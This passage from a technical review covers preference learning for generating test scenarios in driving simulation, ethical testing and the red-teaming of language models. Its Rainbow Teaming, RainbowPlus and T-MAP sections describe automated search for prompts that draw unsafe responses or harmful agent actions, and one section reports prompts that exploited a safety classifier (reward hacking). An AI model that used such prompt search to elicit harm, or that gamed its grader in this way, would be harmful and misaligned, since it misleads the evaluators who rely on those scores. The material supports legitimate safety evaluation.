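People can also choose the best of a larger group. Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues (2023) used this approach in their TrafficRLHF system, described in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*. They had a traffic generator, CTG, continue each of 500 recorded driving scenes in five ways. Annotators watched the five videos and picked the most realistic, or said that none was realistic. Anyone with driving experience could do this after a short introduction.

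An annotator who picks one of $N$ scenarios produces $N-1$ preference pairs, because the chosen scenario is preferred to each of the others. For example, picking the third of five videos produces four pairs, each with the third video as the winner. The researchers trained a neural network on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss to give each scenario a realism score.

The four pairs are not independent, because they all come from one decision. If the annotator misclicks, all four labels may be wrong. Even without mistakes, each win makes the others more likely. Suppose five videos are equally good and the annotator ranks them at random. Any one video beats any other with probability 1/2, but a video that has already beaten three others beats the fourth with probability 4/5, because it is probably near the top of the annotator's ranking. Multiplying four probabilities of 1/2 gives each video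 about a 6 per cent chance of beating all the others, when its real chance is 20 per cent.

The number of pairs therefore overstates the amount of evidence. Five hundred scenes can produce 2,000 pairs or more, but they contain only 500 judgements. An annotator who can pick one of five videos or reject has six possible answers, which carry at most 2.6 bits, while four separate comparisons could carry 4 bits. The pairs also don't show how the four losing videos compare with one another. According to *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), even a complete ranking of five items gives only two independent pairwise results.

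A better approach is to treat the choice as one observation. The Bradley–Terry formula extends naturally to larger groups:

$$P(k \text{ wins}) = \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_j)}$$

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) shows that fitting each full ranking as a whole uses large amounts of data more efficiently than splitting the ranking into pairs.

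When annotators reject all five videos, TrafficRLHF treats the recorded real scene as preferred to each of them. This gives the model an example of realistic traffic even when the generator produced none, and keeps it from learning to reward the least unrealistic of five unrealistic videos.

These labels assume that the annotator would have preferred the real recording, which is reasonable for ordinary traffic, but the substitution could do harm for adversarial tests. Most recordings show uneventful driving, so every rejection would train the model to prefer uneventful scenes, even if the annotator objected only to an implausible swerve.

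Cao and his co-authors set aside 100 of the labelled scenes to check the scoring model. As they added training data, its accuracy quickly levelled off and then became more erratic. They took this as a sign of overfitting, so they used a version trained on only 200 samples. They then used its scores to retrain CTG and two other traffic generators.

| Generator | Vehicles that crash or leave the road, before | After | Deviation from real driving, before | After |
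| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTG | 27.1% | 5.4% | 0.569 | 0.376 |
| BITS | 31.4% | 23% | 1.220 | 0.83 |
| TrafficGen | 39% | 22% | 1.683 | 1.173 |

The deviation compares accelerations and jerk in the simulated traffic with those in the recordings. All three generators improved, even though annotators had seen only CTG's output. The gains were less consistent when CTG had to steer vehicles towards set points on the map, where crashes and road departures fell from 38.7 to 34.1 per cent but the deviation rose from 0.564 to 0.734. The researchers measured success by these statistics and the scoring model's scores, and did not report asking people to judge the retrained generators' traffic.

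Fewer crashes are an improvement in simulated background traffic because most crashes there are errors. But a generator of adversarial tests is supposed to cause crashes, so training it on realism alone could stop it from producing the tests engineers want.

### Learning outcomes and preferences together

In each of these systems, people judge how realistic a scenario looks. SEED-SET, the ethical testing method, instead learns which of two outcomes a particular stakeholder prefers. It has to do this from few simulations, so Parashar and colleagues split the task between two models.

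Both models are Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process predicts a value for any input and estimates how uncertain that prediction is, with lower uncertainty near inputs it has data for. The outcome model predicts what the system under test will do in a scenario, such as how much a power grid will cost and how evenly it will spread voltage. The preference model predicts how highly a stakeholder will rate those outcomes. It learns from pairwise comparisons, using a formula much like Bradley–Terry.

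The split makes learning easier because stakeholders judge a scenario by its outcomes. In the larger power-grid study, each scenario has 40 settings but only four measured outcomes, so the preference model takes four inputs instead of 40.

SEED-SET chooses its next two scenarios by maximising

$$V(x) = I(g;\,y) + \mathbb{E}_{y \mid x}\!\left[\,I(h;\,z) + \mathbb{E}[h(y)]\,\right]$$

where $x$ is the proposed pair of scenarios, $y$ their outcomes, $z$ the stakeholder's judgement, $g$ the outcome model and $h$ the preference model. $I$ is information gain, as in the previous formula. The value of a pair of scenarios is therefore the sum of what it should reveal about the system, what it should reveal about the stakeholder, and how highly the stakeholder is likely to rate it. After each choice, the simulator runs both scenarios, the evaluator picks the preferred outcome, and both models update.

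The researchers tried this on three problems:

| Problem | What a scenario sets | Measured outcomes | Preferred outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power grid | Where to install small energy sources, and their reactive power limits | Voltage fairness, cost, coverage of underserved areas, resilience | High coverage, then low cost |
| Firefighting drone | Positions of buildings and density of trees | Damage from fire retardant, damage from fire, risk of spread | High retardant damage and high risk of spread |
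| Route planning | Start and destination | Closeness to schools and pedestrians, route length | Close to schools and pedestrians, and long |

They compared SEED-SET with random sampling, with a single Gaussian process that maps scenarios directly to preferences, and, except in route planning, with two methods that learn a boundary between preferred and rejected options. SEED-SET did best on all three problems. It found up to twice as many "optimal" tests as the alternatives and covered up to 1.25 times as much of the search space. *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?*, an explainer on Parashar's website, defines an optimal test as one in the top tenth of the preference score. The single Gaussian process also beat random sampling on a small power grid with 5 connection points, but it failed on a grid with 30.

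The drone study also compared the full selection rule with two partial versions. The version using only the two information terms got the lowest preference scores. The version using only the expected rating did better, and the full rule did slightly better still. Most of the advantage in finding preferred scenarios therefore came from selecting for high expected ratings, while the information terms helped a little by widening the search.

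The researchers wrote the preference score themselves to match the instructions they gave the evaluator. For the power grid, the score is coverage minus half the cost. The doubled yield therefore shows that SEED-SET is more efficient at finding the tests its instructions describe, which is useful, but not that those tests reveal more ethical problems.

Whether the evaluator prefers good or bad outcomes also matters. In the power-grid study it prefers good ones, so the search moves towards cases where the grid serves underserved areas cheaply. In the drone study the instructions describe damaging scenarios as harder and therefore preferable. An engineer looking for failures needs instructions like the drone study's, because a preference for good outcomes leads the search to cases where the system does well.

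### A language model in place of stakeholders

These studies used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, as the evaluator instead of a person. In MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems*, Parashar explained that people become tired and inconsistent after hundreds or thousands of scenarios. Each prompt described the task, listed the measured outcomes of two scenarios, stated the stakeholder's criterion and asked the model to choose between the scenarios by answering 1 or 2.

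Substituting a language model for people barely matters when the criterion is precise. In the power-grid study, the model had to prefer the scenario with higher coverage, or the cheaper one if their coverage was within 0.5 of each other. A few lines of code could apply that rule. In the drone study, the average preference score stayed between 5.2 and 5.4 across different models, randomness settings and prompt wordings. This shows that different language models can apply a written rule consistently, but not that the rule captures what a stakeholder wants.

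In a vaguer task, the researchers asked the model for a fair compromise among policymakers, utility operators, community advocates and market operators. When they removed cost from the utility operators' list of concerns, SEED-SET moved towards more expensive scenarios with better coverage. Changing the instructions clearly changes the search, but nobody checked the compromise with members of those groups.

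One study did use records of choices made by people travelling between Sydney and Melbourne. It gave a model data on 12 travellers, then had it judge which of two profiles was more likely to prefer flying. The profiles the model chose resembled real air travellers in average travel time (115 against 125) and party size (1.53 against 1.57), but not in waiting time (87 against 47). Parashar and her co-authors attribute the difference in waiting time to the simulator, which produced long waits too often. According to MIT News, the team still needs to run a user study to find out whether the scenarios help people make real decisions.

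SEED-SET assumes that stakeholders report their preferences truthfully and that those preferences stay the same during testing. It allows for random inconsistency, but not for an advocate who exaggerates to influence the results. The experiments hardly test these assumptions, because the language model that stands in for stakeholders has a fixed prompt, no stake in the outcome and no reason for its preferences to change.

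People's moral views can shift as they answer. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether choosing informative questions still beat asking random ones when simulated people changed their preferences after the first few comparisons. When the choices had few features, a Bayesian method recovered quickly and did better than random questions. When there were many features and the change was drastic, both selective methods tested did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because they based each new question on earlier answers that no longer applied. The advantage also disappeared when the model had the wrong form, such as when a simulated person followed a decision tree and the program fitted a weighted sum.

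SEED-SET also assumes that engineers know every relevant outcome in advance. If residents object to noise but nobody measures it, no number of comparisons will reveal the objection. Even with a complete list of outcomes, SEED-SET only proposes scenarios, and people still have to decide whether the system's behaviour in them is acceptable.

### Asking people only after the search

If an automatic score can guide the search, people may only need to say which discovered failures matter. In *LLM-Assisted Red Teaming of Diffusion Models*, Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) tested Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. A reinforcement learning agent filled gaps in prompts with a personal attribute, a profession and a place, such as "unique", "scientist" and "corporate office". GPT-4o then scored how badly the image matched the prompt, and the agent learned which words led to high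 scores.

The researchers plotted each word combination as a point in three dimensions. The point's colour shows its average failure score, and its size shows how consistent that score was. A person can click on a point to see examples, then choose the failures that most need fixing. In practice, this takes one to four judgements.

The researchers use these few judgements to bring in facts that the search lacks. They don't try to train a model to rank new candidates, which would take more judgements. Their earlier paper, *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded* (2024), gives the example of a vehicle's object detector that fails equally often in rain and in snow. If the vehicle will only operate in a tropical city, a person can dismiss the snow failures immediately. In that paper, the researchers also tried using people during the search, with 1,000 human scores over 100 rounds. The human scores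 added little, because the agent learned much the same behaviour from an automatic measure of how well image and text matched.

People can only choose from what the search has found, which depends heavily on the algorithm. DQN returned to a single word combination 812 times, while PPO never chose any combination more than 26 times and found failures across a much wider range. Someone who saw only the DQN results might conclude that the model had only one serious problem.

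In this work, the person's choice changes the system under test, not the test generator. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on better images for the chosen failure, with equal numbers of men and women. The ratio of male to female images fell from 1.65 to 1.16, and images too unclear for a person to judge the gender fell by 43 per cent. In the earlier paper, the most common failure then changed from artists in research centres to scientists in corporate offices, so a person would have to review the results again to decide whether the new failure also needed fixing.

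## Keeping the winner of each comparison

Fitting a preference model makes sense when people supply the labels, because their time is scarce. A language model can judge thousands of pairs, so engineers can skip the fitted model and compare each new candidate with the one it would replace. Rainbow Teaming introduced this method to language model testing in 2024. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, reports that Rainbow Teaming helped evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models. Many later systems reuse its design.

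### One prompt per cell

Rainbow Teaming builds on MAP-Elites, a search algorithm from 2015 that sorts solutions into a grid of types and keeps the best one it finds for each type. Samvelyan and colleagues used a grid with ten risk categories, such as fraud, along one side and ten styles of wording along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt and the target model's response to it. The method compares a prompt only with others in its own cell, so it can keep a mild failure in one category even if another category produces much worse ones.

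Each round has five steps:

1. The program picks a stored prompt at random, and a different cell to fill.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's category and style.
3. The program discards the new prompt if it is too similar to the one it came from.
4. The target model responds to the new prompt.
5. If the cell is empty, the new prompt takes it. Otherwise the judge compares the new response with the stored one, and the new prompt replaces the old one if its response is more unsafe.

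The judge's instructions list what makes a response worse, such as encouraging a crime, and what makes it better, such as refusing. The judge must then pick one of the two responses. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, also scores each stored response. The program uses those scores to spend more rounds on cells with weak prompts, but not to decide which prompt wins.

The first prompt in a cell is stored without a comparison, and no later step checks whether the winner draws an unsafe response. After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 classed about 92 per cent of the stored prompts as successful against two Llama models, so roughly 8 of the 100 winners in those grids did not draw an unsafe response.

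The program also keeps the stored response instead of querying the target model again. A prompt that drew one unusually bad response can therefore stay in its cell for a long time, even if the model nearly always refuses it.

A version for trivia questions avoids the first of these problems. The target is a small model, and the judge compares its answer with a larger model's answer to the same question. The program records a success only if the judge finds the question factual and the larger model's answer better. Asked to name the ship in *Moby-Dick*, the small model answered "USS Enterprise" and the larger one "Pequod". The larger model serves the same purpose as the reference driver in a driving test, since its correct answer shows that the question was answerable. The judge can also reply "unclear", an option that the safety version lacks.

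### Votes, swapped positions and near-copies

Language models can favour whichever response they read first. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore asked the judge about each pair four times, twice in each order, and took the majority verdict. A judge that always picked the first response would split its votes two against two, so the new candidate would not win a majority.

Voting also reduces random mistakes. Suppose each of the four votes is correct with probability 0.8, the votes are independent, and a tie leaves the stored prompt in place. A worse newcomer then replaces the stored prompt about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent with a single vote. A better newcomer replaces it 82 per cent of the time, barely more than the 80 per cent with a single vote. The benefit is probably smaller in practice, because one model reading the same two responses four times is likely to repeat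 its mistakes.

The votes account for most of the computation. A round takes two calls to the rewriting model, one to the target and four to the judge, so a run of 2,000 rounds takes 14,000 calls, of which 8,000 go to judging. (Each call handles a batch of prompts.)

A prompt that works well in one cell may work in many others with hardly any changes, so the grid could fill up with near-copies. The judge can't detect this, so the similarity check discards any new prompt that has a BLEU score above 0.6 against its parent. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share. The check removed about 24 per cent of new prompts.

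Without the check, the success rate rose from 92 to 99 per cent, but the prompts became much more alike. Their average overlap rose from 0.42 to 0.79, and a standard compression program could shrink the collection by a factor of 6.35 instead of 3.10. The success rate alone would therefore have favoured the more repetitive set. The check compares a prompt only with its parent, so two prompts with different parents can still be near-copies. A reworded prompt can also pass while asking for the same thing.

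### Comparing responses or scoring them

Samvelyan and colleagues tested the value of the comparisons by replacing them with Llama Guard scores. In that version, a new prompt won if Llama Guard gave its response a higher probability of being unsafe than it gave the stored prompt's response. They used both versions to search for failures in Llama 2-chat 7B, and two graders then measured the success of the stored prompts.

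The version that selected by score did better according to Llama Guard and worse according to GPT-4. Its prompts had come to exploit the classifier's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. The researchers also read its prompts and found them to be of lower quality. Llama Guard's probability can't exceed 1, so once the stored prompts had reached that maximum, the search replaced few of them, while the version that used comparisons kept making replacements.

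*AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes the team's own account of why they moved to comparisons. They first selected by score, which filled the grid with ineffective prompts that fooled the classifier. Because this account comes from the same project, it does not count as a second test.

This is one experiment on one target model. Llama Guard produced the scores and Llama 2 70B made the comparisons, so the difference could be due to the change of judge, the change from scoring to comparing, or both. A cleaner test would have used Llama 2 70B for both scoring and comparing. Other studies have compared the two methods directly, and their results help show how far these judges can be trusted. The experiment does show that success as measured by the classifier that selected the prompts is poor evidence of real success. GPT-4 was a better grader here because neither version had used its verdicts to select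 prompts.

The continuing replacements are weaker evidence that the prompts keep improving than they seem, because an inconsistent judge would also replace prompts often. Suppose 500 prompts of randomly varying quality arrive at a cell. The *n*th prompt is the best so far with probability 1/*n*, so a perfectly consistent judge would replace the stored prompt only about six times. A judge that chose at random would replace it about 250 times.

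### What the agreement figures cover

Four of the researchers labelled 100 prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, without knowing what success rate the automatic graders had found. They agreed with each other 83 per cent of the time, with GPT-4 81 per cent of the time and with Llama Guard 78 per cent of the time.

The humans labelled about 70 per cent of the responses unsafe, and two people labelling at random at that rate would agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The 83 per cent agreement between humans is well above chance, but two humans still differed on about one response in six. On this task GPT-4 agreed with a human almost as often as another human did.

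However, the labels applied to single responses. Nobody checked whether humans would have picked the same winner from each pair, and Llama 2 70B, which picked the winners, was not among the graders. The figures support GPT-4's success rates but provide little evidence about the quality of the comparisons.

In another experiment, on cybersecurity, the automatic grader was less accurate. It counted every stored prompt as a success against all four target models. Human experts confirmed 94 and 92 per cent of these successes for two of the models and 80 per cent for the other two, so up to a fifth for any one model were false positives.

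### When stored winners go out of date

Samvelyan and colleagues also used the winning prompts to improve a model. They filled 15 grids with prompts that worked against Llama 2-chat 7B, trained the model to refuse the 1,200 prompts in 12 of the grids, and tested it on the 300 prompts in the other three. The attack success rate on those 300 fell from 92 to 0.3 per cent, with GPT-4 as the judge.

They then ran the whole search again on the retrained model, and 39 per cent of the prompts in the new grid succeeded. Testing only with the held-out prompts would have made the model look almost immune. Those prompts were new to the model, but they came from the original search, which targeted its earlier version.

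### The cost of comparing

When each cell holds only one prompt, each new prompt needs one comparison. Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025), in *RainbowPlus*, wanted to keep many prompts per cell, because a prompt that loses narrowly may still expose a different weakness. They argue that this would require too many comparisons.

Ranking $m$ items by comparing every pair takes

$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2}$$

comparisons, or 45 for ten prompts and 4,950 for a hundred. At four votes each, the 45 comparisons need 180 calls to the judge. Scoring ten prompts separately takes ten calls.

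Dang and colleagues reach the same total in a different way. They imagine a version of Rainbow Teaming in which a new prompt joins a cell only if it beats every prompt already there. The second prompt needs one comparison, the third needs two, and so on up to nine for the tenth, which again adds up to 45. For 100 cells, that is 4,500 comparisons, whereas scoring the same new prompts takes 900 evaluations.

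Nobody had proposed running that version, and its rule requires unnecessary comparisons if the judge is consistent. A newcomer that beats the best prompt in the cell would then also beat the rest, so one comparison is enough. Even a full ranking of ten prompts needs at most 25 comparisons if the program places each new prompt by comparing it with the middle of the ranked list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. These shortcuts fail when the judge's preferences are circular, such as when it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Comparing every pair is therefore useful mainly when the judge may be inconsistent.

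RainbowPlus drops comparisons. A small version of Llama Guard 3 estimates the probability that each response is unsafe, and the program keeps every prompt that scores above 0.6 and never removes it. Unlike a comparison, this rule can reject every candidate for a cell. In one set of trials, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 cut the number of prompts kept from 210 to 102 and raised the success rate from 66 to 94 per cent.

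Dang and colleagues ran both systems for 1,000 rounds against four models, starting from six different sets of prompts. The table gives averages over the six:

| Target model | Success, Rainbow Teaming | Success, RainbowPlus | Prompts kept by RainbowPlus | Hours, Rainbow Teaming | Hours, RainbowPlus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.5% | 71.3% | 8,100 | 14.8 | 10.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.9% | 76.9% | 7,165 | 1.2 | 8.4 |
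| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 81.6% | 6,370 | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| Ministral 8B | 59.1% | 88.1% | 10,418 | 2.5 | 6.6 |

RainbowPlus was faster than Rainbow Teaming on two models and slower on the other two. Rainbow Teaming kept 100 prompts, while RainbowPlus kept 64 to 104 times as many.

The success rates are harder to interpret. A larger version of Llama Guard 3 did the final grading, so the selector and the grader came from the same family and may make the same mistakes. Samvelyan and colleagues had already shown that selecting by a classifier's score can inflate the success rate measured by that classifier. A grader from another family, or human labels on a sample, would have tested for this. RainbowPlus also generated 20 candidates per round, while Rainbow Teaming, as Dang and colleagues define it, generates one, so some of RainbowPlus's advantage may come from having more candidates to choose from.

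The 10,418 prompts that RainbowPlus found for Ministral could include thousands of close variants. Dang and colleagues found its prompts about as varied as Rainbow Teaming's on three of the four models and somewhat less varied on Gemma. But they measured this on a reduced set with one prompt per cell, because the calculation was too slow for the full collection.

### Replacing the weakest prompt

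A cell can also hold several prompts. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives each cell a fixed number of places, and a new prompt enters if there is room. If the cell is full, the new prompt replaces the lowest-scoring one only if Llama Guard 3 gives the response to the new prompt a higher probability of being unsafe. Each new prompt needs one evaluation, however many prompts the cell holds, and a strong prompt stays until enough stronger ones arrive to replace it.

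Wang and colleagues' system also differs from Rainbow Teaming in how it assigns prompts to cells. Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell first and relies on the rewriting model to produce a prompt that fits, while their system classifies each prompt and response afterwards. If a prompt meant for the fraud category draws a response that reveals private information instead, Rainbow Teaming files it under fraud and their system files it under privacy. Samvelyan and colleagues had avoided this kind of classification because the classifier can be wrong.

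The difference shows up in coverage, the share of cells that contain at least one prompt. When Wang and colleagues sorted both systems' prompts into the same 154 cells, Rainbow Teaming's covered 40 to 66 per cent of them, depending on the target model, and their own system's 96 to 98 per cent. A grid that appears full according to its own labels can therefore have large gaps. Part of their system's advantage, however, came from training its generators to produce prompts that the classifiers would place in particular cells.

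They checked for this by having a model from outside the project relabel the styles. Their system's total score, which adds up the probabilities of harm across the grid, fell by 2 to 10 per cent but stayed ahead of the two other methods checked, which did not include Rainbow Teaming. The check supports the claim that the prompts vary in style, but it doesn't test whether the responses were harmful, because the probabilities still came from Llama Guard 3.

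### Later selection rules

Several newer systems still use the grid but replace comparisons with scores. *RedTWIZ* (2025) gives each conversation a score from 0 to 1. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) keeps the highest-scoring prompt in each cell and uses one small language model for scoring in both the search and the final results. Using the same model makes the results easy to reproduce, but a prompt that it scores too high during the search will also be scored too high in the final results.

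*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the grid with groups of prompts that have similar text. Nobody has to list the categories in advance, but two prompts in different groups may expose the same weakness in different words.

*T-MAP* (2026) combines scores with comparisons. It tests agents, which act through software tools, so the judge looks at the agent's whole trajectory and not just its final reply. The judge first places each run on one of four levels:

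- The agent refused.
- The agent tried to act, but the tools returned an error.
- The agent completed part of the harmful task.
- The agent completed all of it.

A new prompt replaces the stored one if it reaches a higher level and is rejected if it reaches a lower one. The judge compares the two trajectories only when the levels are equal, and it prefers the one that did more harm or got further with the task.

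This saves comparisons where the difference is obvious. It also avoids the problem that stalled the search by Llama Guard score, because the judge can still choose between two prompts that both reached the top level. The level also shows whether a winner caused any harm. The weak point is the initial rating. If the judge wrongly places a partial success at the top level, that prompt will beat every other partial success without a comparison.

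## Using preferences to train the generator

A selection rule can only choose from the candidates the generator produces. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is an effective example. A batch of 32 then has about a 3 per cent chance of containing at least one ($1 - 0.999^{32} \approx 0.03$), and engineers would need roughly 3,000 candidates for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. A better judge doesn't change those odds. If training the generator raised the share of effective examples to one in 50, a batch of 32 would have about a 48 per cent chance of containing at least one.

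The odds also get worse as the system under test improves, because each fix removes failures that the generator could find easily. Training the generator on preference pairs can move it towards the failures that remain. Three recent driving systems and one for AI agents do this with direct preference optimization (DPO) or a close variant.

### How DPO works

A generator trained only to cause harm would soon propose cars that spin in place to hit the car under test. Training therefore starts from a reference model of normal behaviour, such as one that predicts how vehicles move in recorded traffic, and the generator begins as a copy of it. The aim is to find the generator $G$ that maximises

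$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim G}[v(y)] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, G_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $y$ is a candidate, $v(y)$ its adversarial value and $G_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(G(y)/G_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ over the candidates that $G$ proposes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the generator favours candidates that are unlikely under the reference model. The temperature $\tau$ sets the price of that departure.

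Writing out the divergence turns the objective into the average of $v(y) - \tau \log(G(y)/G_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$, which equals

$$-\tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, G^*) + \tau \log Z, \qquad G^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, G_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{v(y)/\tau}$$

$Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $G^*$ add up to 1. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so $G^*$ is the best generator. Its probability for each candidate is the candidate's probability under normal behaviour multiplied by exp(value/temperature) and divided by $Z$.

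| Path of the other car | Normal probability | Value | Best, $\tau=2$ | Best, $\tau=1$ | Best, $\tau=0.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays in its lane | 0.90 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Merges close ahead | 0.09 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Cuts in sharply | 0.01 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.84 |

A path with a normal probability of exactly zero stays at zero, but learned models rarely assign exactly zero. If the traffic model gives a spinning car a probability of 0.0001 and that path has a value of 10, then at a temperature of 1 it becomes more probable than the other three paths combined. A separate check for impossible paths is therefore still needed, even when the generator is kept close to normal behaviour.

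Nobody can compute $G^*$ directly, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible path. DPO gets around this by rearranging the formula to give the value:

$$v(y) = \tau \log \frac{G^*(y)}{G_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \tau \log Z$$

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two values, and $Z$ is the same for two paths in the same scene, so it cancels. The probability that the preferred path $y_w$ beats the rejected path $y_l$ becomes

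$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\!\left(\tau \log \frac{G(y_w)}{G_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \tau \log \frac{G(y_l)}{G_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. At the start, the generator equals the reference model, so the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred path and halves that of the rejected one, then at a temperature of 1 the formula gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. Because only the gap counts, the loss can also fall while both paths become less probable, provided the rejected one falls further. Rafailov and colleagues published this derivation for language models in 2023, and *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) applies it to traffic.

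### SAGE: feasible paths first

Nie and colleagues build SAGE's training pairs from groups of candidate paths for the same scene. Any feasible path (one that passes the map check) is preferred to any infeasible one. Two feasible paths form a pair only if their scores differ by more than a set margin, because the label on a near-tie would be mostly noise.

If five of eight paths are feasible, the map check yields 15 pairs and the scores yield up to ten more. Pairing only the best path with the worst would yield only one pair. The researchers compared the two approaches and found that training on the larger set was steadier and converged faster.

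They also tested the map rule. When the rule had strict priority, nearly 90 per cent of the generated paths were feasible throughout training. Without it, feasibility fell sharply because the generator learned to take shortcuts off the road. A weighted penalty did better than no rule but worse than strict priority. Strict priority makes the rule absolute in the training labels, but about one path in ten from the generator still broke the map rules, so engineers still have to check the finished paths.

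A generator trained this way has one fixed balance between danger and realism. Testers may want extreme scenarios one day and ordinary ones the next, so Nie and colleagues train two experts on opposite preferences:

$$\text{danger expert: } wD - (1-w)U \qquad \text{realism expert: } (1-w)D - wU$$

Here $D$ is danger, $U$ is unnaturalness and $w$ is a number above 0.5. Suppose $w = 0.8$, and compare a sharp cut-in with a danger of 10 and an unnaturalness of 6 to a close merge with a danger of 4 and an unnaturalness of 1. The danger expert's formula scores the cut-in higher, at 6.8 to the merge's 3.0, while the realism expert's formula scores the merge higher, at 0 to the cut-in's −2.8.

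To get a balance in between, SAGE averages the two networks' parameters:

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\mathrm{real}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\mathrm{adv}}$$

If a parameter is 0.2 in the realism expert and 0.6 in the danger expert, setting $\lambda = 0.25$ gives a value of 0.3 without further training.

Averaging the two experts' parameters probably works because both are adjusted versions of the same pretrained model and have stayed close to it. Averaging two unrelated neural networks would normally produce a useless one. Nie and colleagues measured rewards along the line between the experts and found that blended models matched or beat the average of the experts' rewards. Blending parameters also gave more realistic paths at any given level of danger than blending the experts' outputs. Their proof that a blend is nearly optimal assumes that rewards around the experts have a single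 smooth peak, and its guarantee weakens with the square of the distance between the experts.

The researchers compared SAGE with several generators, including CAT, which selects dangerous paths from a fixed traffic model. They ran each generator against a car that replayed its recorded path and against a trained driving policy that could react. The penalties in the table come from the replay tests.

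| Generator | Attack success, replayed path | Attack success, trained policy | Penalty for unnatural behaviour | Penalty for crossing lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based | 100% | 65.6% | 2.80 | 7.72 |
| CAT | 94.9% | 30.3% | 8.94 | 9.08 |
| SAGE, danger weight 0 | 16.3% | 11.2% | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| SAGE, danger weight 0.5 | 50.4% | 13.7% | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| SAGE, danger weight 1 | 76.2% | 28.4% | 1.43 | 1.08 |

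At full danger weight, SAGE causes nearly as many failures in the trained policy as CAT does, with much lower penalties. Part of that advantage probably arises because SAGE trains and selects against a penalty for unnatural driving. SAGE doesn't train on how closely its speeds match those in recorded traffic, and on that measure it did worse than CAT. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that SAGE finds coherent but rare behaviour. Yet the difference in speed was largest at danger weight 0, where SAGE was hardly attacking, so rare attacks can't fully explain it.

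Driving policies trained with SAGE crashed in 31 per cent of SAGE's scenes, compared with 37 per cent for policies trained with CAT and 44 per cent for policies trained only on recorded traffic. On CAT's scenes, the policies trained with CAT crashed slightly less often than those trained with SAGE (29.8 per cent against 30.7), and on the rule-based scenes the policies trained with those rules did best. SAGE's training also raised the difficulty gradually, which could account for some of its advantage.

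### ADV-0: labels that follow the driver

SAGE builds its training pairs before any driving policy starts learning from its scenarios. ADV-0, the system in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, keeps retraining its generator while the policy learns.

The adversarial value is the policy's return with the sign reversed. The policy earns rewards for progress, speed and reaching its destination, and loses 10 points for a collision or for leaving the road. The generator is therefore rewarded for anything that lowers this return, including making the policy stall at a junction. In one check, selecting paths by estimated return produced a failure without a collision 21 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when selecting for collisions alone. Selecting for collisions alone caused somewhat more crashes (57 per cent against 51).

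Training repeats these steps:

1. The generator proposes 32 paths for the other vehicle in a scene.
2. The program estimates the policy's return against each path by laying the path over up to five of the policy's recent drives through that scene.
3. It pairs paths whose estimates differ by more than a margin and that lie far enough apart on the road. The path with the lower return wins.
4. DPO updates the generator, with the original traffic model as the fixed reference.
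5. The policy trains against paths from the updated generator, and its new drives replace the oldest ones in memory.

Step 2 uses recorded drives to avoid running a full simulation for every candidate, but those drives don't change in response to a new path. The researchers checked the estimates against 12,800 full simulations. The estimates ranked two paths correctly 80 per cent of the time when their true returns differed by more than 5 points, and identified the worst of the 32 paths in 61 per cent of cases. The policy's average return was 29.9 on the selected paths, 27.6 on the actual worst paths and 43.2 on random ones, so when the estimates missed the worst path, the one selected was usually almost as bad.

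Filtering alone produced most of the increase in collisions. When the program picked paths by the traffic model's probabilities, 12.5 per cent of the scenes ended in a collision for the trained policies. Picking by estimated return raised this to 36.3 per cent without any change to the generator, and training the generator added only 4.4 percentage points. Collisions were already common enough among the candidates for selection to find them. Training did more to produce unusual scenarios, raising the share in rare clusters of paths from 14 to 25 per cent.

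To find out whether refreshing the labels matters, the researchers trained driving policies in five ways, with five runs of each:

| How the policy trained | Route completed | Crash rate | Reward | Safety cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded traffic only | 67.2% | 34.4% | 42.66 | 0.600 |
| Fixed generator, paths resampled by return | 69.0% | 31.4% | 44.35 | 0.590 |
| Generator trained on fixed pairs | 71.8% | 37.8% | 43.14 | 0.597 |
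| Generator trained on current preferences and imitation of real traffic | 70.7% | 29.1% | 45.47 | 0.571 |
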